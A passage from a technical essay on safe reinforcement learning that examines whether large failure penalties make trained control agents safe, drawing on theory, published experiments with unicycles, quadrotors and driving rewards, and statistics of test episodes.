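The SMBPO algorithm trains several neural networks to predict the next state. One way to approximate T̂ would be to take the set of their average predictions, but in a continuous space these few points will almost never include the exact next state. The model is therefore not calibrated as the theorem requires.

SMBPO also averages over the models' predictions instead of taking the minimum, because Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better and suggest that the minimum was too conservative and harmed exploration. But the average is no longer a lower bound on the true Q. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, so a one-off penalty of 10.6 is just enough. Nine of ten models predict that an action leads to a safe state worth 50, and the tenth predicts a crash worth −10.6. The average is 43.9, so the agent prefers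 this action to a certainly safe one worth 40, whereas with the minimum it would choose the safe one.

The theorem also requires the exact solution for all states and actions. SMBPO instead fits a network to sampled steps, 10% of them real and the rest simulated by the models. It builds on soft actor-critic, so it also rewards random actions, whereas the theorem is about a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q_low.

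The algorithm estimates C from the rewards seen so far, so the estimate can be too low early in training. If the true range is 0 to 1 but the agent has only seen rewards between 0.2 and 0.8, the formula with H = 10 gives C = −0.14, while the true range requires C to be greater than 0.106. Thomas and colleagues chose H = 10 over H = 5 because it worked slightly better, so C may also be too low if failures take longer than 10 steps.

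These changes may well be sensible in practice, but the theorem does not apply to the agents SMBPO produces. Even with an exact implementation, we would still not know how far the trained network is from Q_low.

### What would settle the question

A limit on the gap at every state that the trained policy can reach would be enough for a guarantee, provided the time to failure is bounded. Suppose neither the system nor the policy involves chance, and the gap is at most ε at every reachable state in the kernel. If the policy ever left the kernel, it would fail within T_f + 1 steps of the last state inside. Its discounted risk from that state would be at least γ^(T_f+1), but the sharper bound from earlier limits it to ε/(p − p*). Both cannot be true if

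p > p* + ε/γ^(T_f+1),

so any trained policy that meets this condition is safe from every starting state the limit covers.

For the car, T_f is 20 steps and a penalty of 40 metres is enough for optimal policies. With ε = 10, a penalty above about 52 would be enough for trained ones. If the gap were instead 10% of p, any p above about 46 would be enough. A gap that grows with the penalty is therefore much less harmful when it is limited at every reachable state than when it is limited only at the start. The gap has to be a smaller fraction of p when failure takes longer. If T_f is 500 steps, it has to stay below about 0.65%.

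Such a limit is hard to establish because, for the car, one wrong action near the edge of the kernel creates a gap of about 0.8(p − 40). Such a mistake may not show up in average returns or average training errors. One could instead try to limit the critic's one-step error. If it is at most β for every state and action, the policy that always takes the highest-rated action has a gap of at most 2β/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 with this bound requires a β of at most 0.05. With the errors of about 10 in *One for All*, the bound is about 2,000.

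A continuous critic cannot meet that requirement across the whole kernel. With p = 1,000, the car's critic is wrong by at least 400 somewhere at the edge, which implies a β of at least 4. A limit only on reachable states could still hold if the policy always turns back before entering the part of the kernel where the critic is unreliable.

In smooth systems, limiting the gap from the optimal return at every reachable state does not guarantee safety. In the one-dimensional example with τ = 1.5, an overshoot of δ lowers the agent's return by about p · δ^(1/τ), which approaches zero as δ does. A policy can therefore stay within 1 of the optimal return at every reachable state and still fail. It fails after about 10 units of time with p = 1,000 and after about 21 with p = 1,000,000.

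Testing cannot establish the limit either, because it covers only a sample of the reachable states. As *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* points out, a critic's values are extrapolations outside the region it was trained on. To cover every reachable state, an engineer would need a reliable model of the system, and could often use that model to build a safety filter whose guarantee does not depend on ε.

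## What trained agents do when the penalty is raised

In tests by Yun and colleagues on two tasks, agents often or almost always broke a safety limit when the penalty was 1, but almost never did when it was raised to 1,000. The safer agents also followed their target path less closely on both tasks, which the theorem on sufficient penalties does not predict.

The agents were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) as a comparison for PS2-RL, the method with a built-in safety filter. The first task was to steer a simulated unicycle along a path that weaves 2.5 metres to either side of a centre line, in a lane that extends only 1.8 metres to either side. The second was the quadrotor's loop under a ceiling. Each method had ten training runs per task, and each resulting agent was tested on 1,000 episodes. The errors in the table are averages over the middle half of the ten agents.

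| Method | Unicycle, safe episodes | Unicycle, sideways error | Quadrotor, safe episodes | Quadrotor, position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC with a multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL (filter) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
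| MPS (filter) | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

With the higher penalty, no quadrotor rose more than 4 millimetres above the ceiling, compared with 62 centimetres with the lower penalty. The least safe of the ten agents failed in 2 of its 1,000 episodes. The standard deviation across agents was three times the mean, as it is when only one of ten values is non-zero, so nearly all of the excess height came from one agent.

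### Whether the penalties were sufficient

In these tests, the agent receives the penalty on every step outside the safe region, but the episode continues and the agent can return. This differs from both conventions described earlier, so the formula for p* does not apply directly. The reward function still allows a rough check.

The unicycle loses 50 × (sideways error/1.8)² in reward per step. Where the path is furthest outside the lane, a unicycle at the lane's edge is 0.7 metres from the path and loses about 7.6 per step. A penalty of 1 is smaller than that, so even the optimal policy leaves the lane. Theory therefore predicts the 1.8%, which is not the result of poor training.

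A unicycle that follows the path to the edge of the lane, then drives along the edge until the path comes back, loses about 800 over the whole episode. Leaving the lane could avoid at most that loss, but a single step outside incurs a penalty of 1,000. The optimal policy for a unicycle that starts on the path is therefore safe at the higher penalty, and the trained agents were safe too.

The penalised agents were far from optimal, though. Their sideways error was 1.11 metres, roughly halfway between the 0.36 or so from driving along the edge in this way and the 1.77 from driving straight down the middle of the lane. PS2-RL's error was 0.53 metres, and at the task's own weights the difference is worth about 5,900 per episode. Since the PS2-RL agents are safe, the penalised agents' optimality gap, before discounting, must be at least about that large, or nearly six times the penalty for one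 step outside. A bound on risk that divides this gap by the penalty would have ruled out nothing, yet the agents never failed. They lost performance without adding risk, like the robot that touches nothing.

Yun and colleagues tested no penalty between 1 and 1,000. Since leaving the lane gains less than 10 per step, a penalty of 10 or 20 might have been enough. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, and this task would have been a good test of that.

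For the quadrotor, position and velocity errors reduce the PS2-RL agents' reward by about 350 per episode. The penalty for one step above the ceiling is larger than the reward they could gain by tracking both perfectly, so the optimal policy is probably safe here too, although the reward also depends on attitude and control effort. If so, the few remaining failures came from imperfect training.

Two details of the set-up favour the penalised agents. On the quadrotor task, they started from a network that could already fly the loop, as the PS2-RL agents did, so they never had to learn to fly while incurring a large penalty for mistakes. The unicycle agents had no such start, which may be one reason they became so cautious. For every method, Yun and colleagues also tested each agent periodically over ten episodes and kept one version per training run. The results cover only those versions,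 so they would not show an agent learning to avoid failure and later forgetting, which Lipton and colleagues observed.

### Penalties against constraints and filters

The constrained agents did much worse than those with the large penalty. CPO and SAC with a multiplier both had a cost limit of zero, but on both tasks the least safe agent from each method failed in every episode. One CPO unicycle ended up 77 metres outside its lane. The unicycles trained with a multiplier followed the path as closely as those with a penalty of 1, which suggests that the multiplier was still too low when training ended.

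This is evidence for penalties, but only when the limit is zero, where their defenders already had the better argument. The methods also may not have been equally well tuned, because Yun and colleagues used the value from PS2-RL for any setting that applied to several methods.

The penalised agents had mixed results against filters. They tracked more closely than CBF-RL on both tasks. On the quadrotor task, they also had smaller position errors than MPS and than PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy, although that version of PS2-RL tracked velocity better. CBF-RL's sideways error of 1.75 metres is almost what a unicycle would get by ignoring the path and driving down the middle. MPS did not keep every unicycle in its lane, apparently because its filter switched abruptly between policies near the edge. A filter can therefore reduce performance more than a large penalty does, and PS2-RL's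 lead comes as much from a good backup policy as from filtering.

*ROSARL* reports a similar result for its learned penalty. In the PointGoal1-Hard task, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, and a collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. The paper compared four methods, with ten training runs each: TRPO with the −1 reward, TRPO with a multiplier, CPO, and TRPO with the learned penalty in place of the −1. The multiplier and CPO again had a limit of zero, which had worked best for them. The first three methods learned to collect reward quickly in short episodes that often ended in a collision. The learned penalty reduced the failure rate "dramatically", but the agents also earned less reward, partly because the reward for moving towards the goal favours direct routes.

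Plain TRPO already received a penalty of 1 for a collision, so the experiment compares a small penalty with a larger, learned one. The effect is in the same direction as in the unicycle results. However, the learned penalty changes during training, so the experiment does not show which fixed value would have been enough.

A second task, Pillar, tested whether the robot still stayed safe when random actions sometimes replaced its own. The robot had to drive around one large hazard. The randomness had little effect on the failure rate over five training runs at each of three noise levels. *ROSARL* attributes this partly to the simple layout, which lets a robot stay far from the hazard.

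The small grid with lava was the only environment where a range of fixed penalties was tested, from 0 to 5. Low penalties led to unsafe policies, and high ones slowed learning. The learned penalty fell in between, with few failures and a moderate training time. Slower learning is a drawback of a large penalty even where the optimal policy stays the same.

### When the designer allows some violations

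Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark did not examine the role of the multiplier, so its results don't show whether a fixed penalty beats an adjustable one. They trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers, from 0.1 to 10, on eight tasks from the benchmark's successor, Safety-Gymnasium. For each cost limit, they compared the best fixed multiplier with two that adjust during training, one using the basic update and the other the PID version, both described earlier.

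The table gives the average return on the four navigation tasks with a limit of 10, followed by the average cost in brackets. Each entry averages ten training runs.

| Task | Best fixed multiplier | Basic update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Goal | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Button | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Push | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) |

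The fixed multiplier had the highest return within the limit on Circle, and the basic update had the highest on Button, Push and Goal. With a limit of 25, the PID update did best on Circle, Button and Push, and all three methods exceeded the limit on Goal. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the limit.

This is a weak result for fixed penalties. The fixed multiplier was chosen using the results of a sweep of 25 values, whereas an adjustable multiplier needs one training run. Even so, the fixed multiplier kept the average cost within the limit in only four of the eight navigation comparisons, compared with five for the basic update and four for PID.

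On Circle, the best fixed multiplier for a cost limit of 25 gave a cost of only 4.8, barely more than the 3.9 for a limit of 10. This may be the same problem as in the two-state example, where no fixed penalty singled out the behaviour in between.

None of these agents came close to zero cost, so the study does not test whether a large enough penalty prevents failure altogether. It does show a steep trade-off between safety and reward on Goal, where the agents that met the cost limit of 10 earned less than a third of the reward that the PID agents earned by breaking it. *CSPO* also observes that penalty methods need carefully tuned penalty factors, which are often large.

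### Failures during training

Thomas and colleagues counted the failures that an agent accumulates while it learns. They trained SMBPO, their model-based algorithm, five times on each of four simulated robots: a hopper, an ant and a humanoid that must not fall over, and a cheetah whose head must not touch the ground.

SMBPO matched or exceeded the rewards of several model-free safety methods with far fewer failures, though it still had some. In a further test, fixing the penalty C at higher values by hand led to substantially fewer failures, but the agents took longer to reach high rewards.

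That last test is more informative than the main comparison because only the penalty changed. In the main comparison, SMBPO also had a learned model of the robot, which lets an agent predict a fall before it has experienced many. The other methods were further handicapped by the low discount factor they used to estimate danger. Thomas and colleagues tuned this separate factor for one of them, Recovery RL, and reused the chosen values, 0.5 and 0.6, for the rest. At 0.6, a fall ten steps away counts for only 0.6% of an immediate one, so these agents had very little warning.

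MBPO, which is SMBPO with the penalty C set to 0, is a fairer baseline. It learned about as fast as SMBPO but failed more often. This result supports the view that a penalty makes learning safer once the agent can predict the consequences of its actions. It doesn't show how often the fully trained agents would fail, because the failure count covers all of training, including the early stages when the agents were still unskilled.

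### Whether penalties in driving research are large enough

Even if a large enough penalty would work, designers may choose one that is too small. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked the rewards used in published research on self-driving cars. For nine papers, they could estimate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of them, the car that crashed received a higher reward.

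They then worked out how often a car could crash before a reward would rank driving below staying parked. Suppose a completed trip of d kilometres earns R, a crash halfway earns R/2 minus a penalty P, and a parked car earns nothing. If a fraction q of trips succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

qR + (1 − q)(R/2 − P) = 0.

The car then covers [q/(1 − q) + 1/2] · d kilometres per crash. Writing M for that distance and solving for P gives

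P = R · M/d.

The penalty therefore has to equal the reward for driving the shortest average distance between crashes that a designer would accept. If that distance is 100,000 kilometres and the car earns a reward of 1 per metre, the penalty must be 100 million.

The published penalties were nowhere near large enough. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such a driver does. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

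More recent work uses the same kind of penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a fixed negative reward on collision as the simplest way to represent safety and cites a dozen papers that use one. It notes that this treats a near miss the same as a safe drive. In *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the car receives −5 for a collision and +10 for reaching the destination. Counting only those two rewards, driving is better than staying parked if more than one trip in three succeeds. The car also receives rewards for progress and speed, so driving is better even at lower success rates.

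These figures are not directly comparable with the penalty of about 38 metres that was enough for the braking car. That car can avoid every collision, so the penalty only has to outweigh what it gains by colliding. The test by Knox and colleagues concerns a car that cannot avoid every crash and has to decide whether to drive at all. A reward that fails this test can still have a safe optimal policy in a simulator where careful driving is always safe. On real roads, where some risk remains, the penalty determines how much crash risk the car will accept in order to drive, and these penalties are far too low.

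Designers have a reason to keep penalties low. If the penalty for crashing is very large, an agent that still drives badly may learn that not driving is its best option, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, as the warm start on the quadrotor task does, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. A multiplier with a limit of zero also starts low and rises, but it may stop rising long before it reflects the acceptable risk.

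In practice, designers seem to settle on whatever penalty works with the learning algorithm. Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the reward for eight of the papers, and in every case they had adjusted it by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily.

### What test episodes can show

If a policy fails independently with probability r in each episode, its probability of completing n episodes without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on r of about 3/n. A thousand episodes without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 0.3%, which applies only to that policy and the starting conditions tested.

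A unicycle episode lasts 20 seconds, so a failure rate of 0.3% per episode would mean a 42% chance of at least one failure in an hour of similar driving. A quadrotor episode lasts only about two seconds, so 1,000 of them amount to 35 minutes of flight. The quadrotor always started within 0.1 metres of the same position along each axis, and on both tasks Yun and colleagues accepted only starting states from which the PS2-RL backup policy could return to safety. The tests therefore leave out much of the viability kernel.

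The ten unicycle agents with the large penalty completed a combined 10,000 episodes without a failure, which puts their average failure rate below 0.03%. But an engineer deploys one agent, and pooling the episodes does not lower the limit on that agent's failure rate. It could fail in 0.2% of episodes if the other nine were safer.

An engineer who wants to train a new agent with the same method needs to know how often training produces an unsafe agent. The sample size for estimating that is ten training runs, however many episodes each agent completes. If none of the ten runs produces an unsafe agent, the true proportion of unsafe agents could still be as high as 26%. Bringing that limit below 1% would take 299 runs with no unsafe agents.

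The same arithmetic limits what the tests show about filters. The least safe quadrotor agent with the large penalty failed in 2 of 1,000 episodes, and a PS2-RL agent failed in none. If the two agents had the same true failure rate and failed twice in total, both failures would be the penalised agent's about a quarter of the time. The reason to believe that PS2-RL is safer is its proof, along with the assumptions the proof depends on. To confirm a rate of one failure in a million by testing alone, an engineer would need about three million episodes without a failure.

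### An experiment that would separate the three views

The unicycle would be a good test case because it has only three state variables, so a program could compute its viability kernel and optimal policies on a fine grid. An experimenter could then calculate the sufficient penalty p* and measure each trained agent's optimality gap directly.

The main test would use a one-off failure penalty that ends the episode, at six values from a tenth of p* to 10,000 times p*. Each value would need 59 training runs, since 59 runs without an unsafe agent would put the proportion of unsafe agents below 5%. Testing a filter and a multiplier with a limit of zero would take another 59 runs each, bringing the total to 472, about a fifth of the 2,480 that Spoor and colleagues did. The test episodes should start just inside the edge of the kernel, where mistakes are most likely, and an optimiser should search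 for starting states that lead to failure.

If a large enough penalty suffices in practice, failures should disappear at some penalty above p* and not return as the penalty rises, with little loss of task return. If safety is better treated as a constraint, agents trained with a multiplier should become as safe as those trained with a very large penalty and get a higher task return, without anyone having to calculate p*. If safety has to be enforced outside the reward, the search should find failures in both groups at every penalty, but none in the filtered agents.

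The filter is certain to do well on safety when its model is perfect, so the experimenter should also repeat the tests with dynamics that differ from those in both the filter's model and the training simulator, such as weaker steering. Further runs could shorten the discount time until no finite penalty is enough to make the optimal policy safe, as in the one-dimensional example. These runs would show whether trained agents learn to exploit very long delays before failure or control the unicycle too imprecisely to do so.
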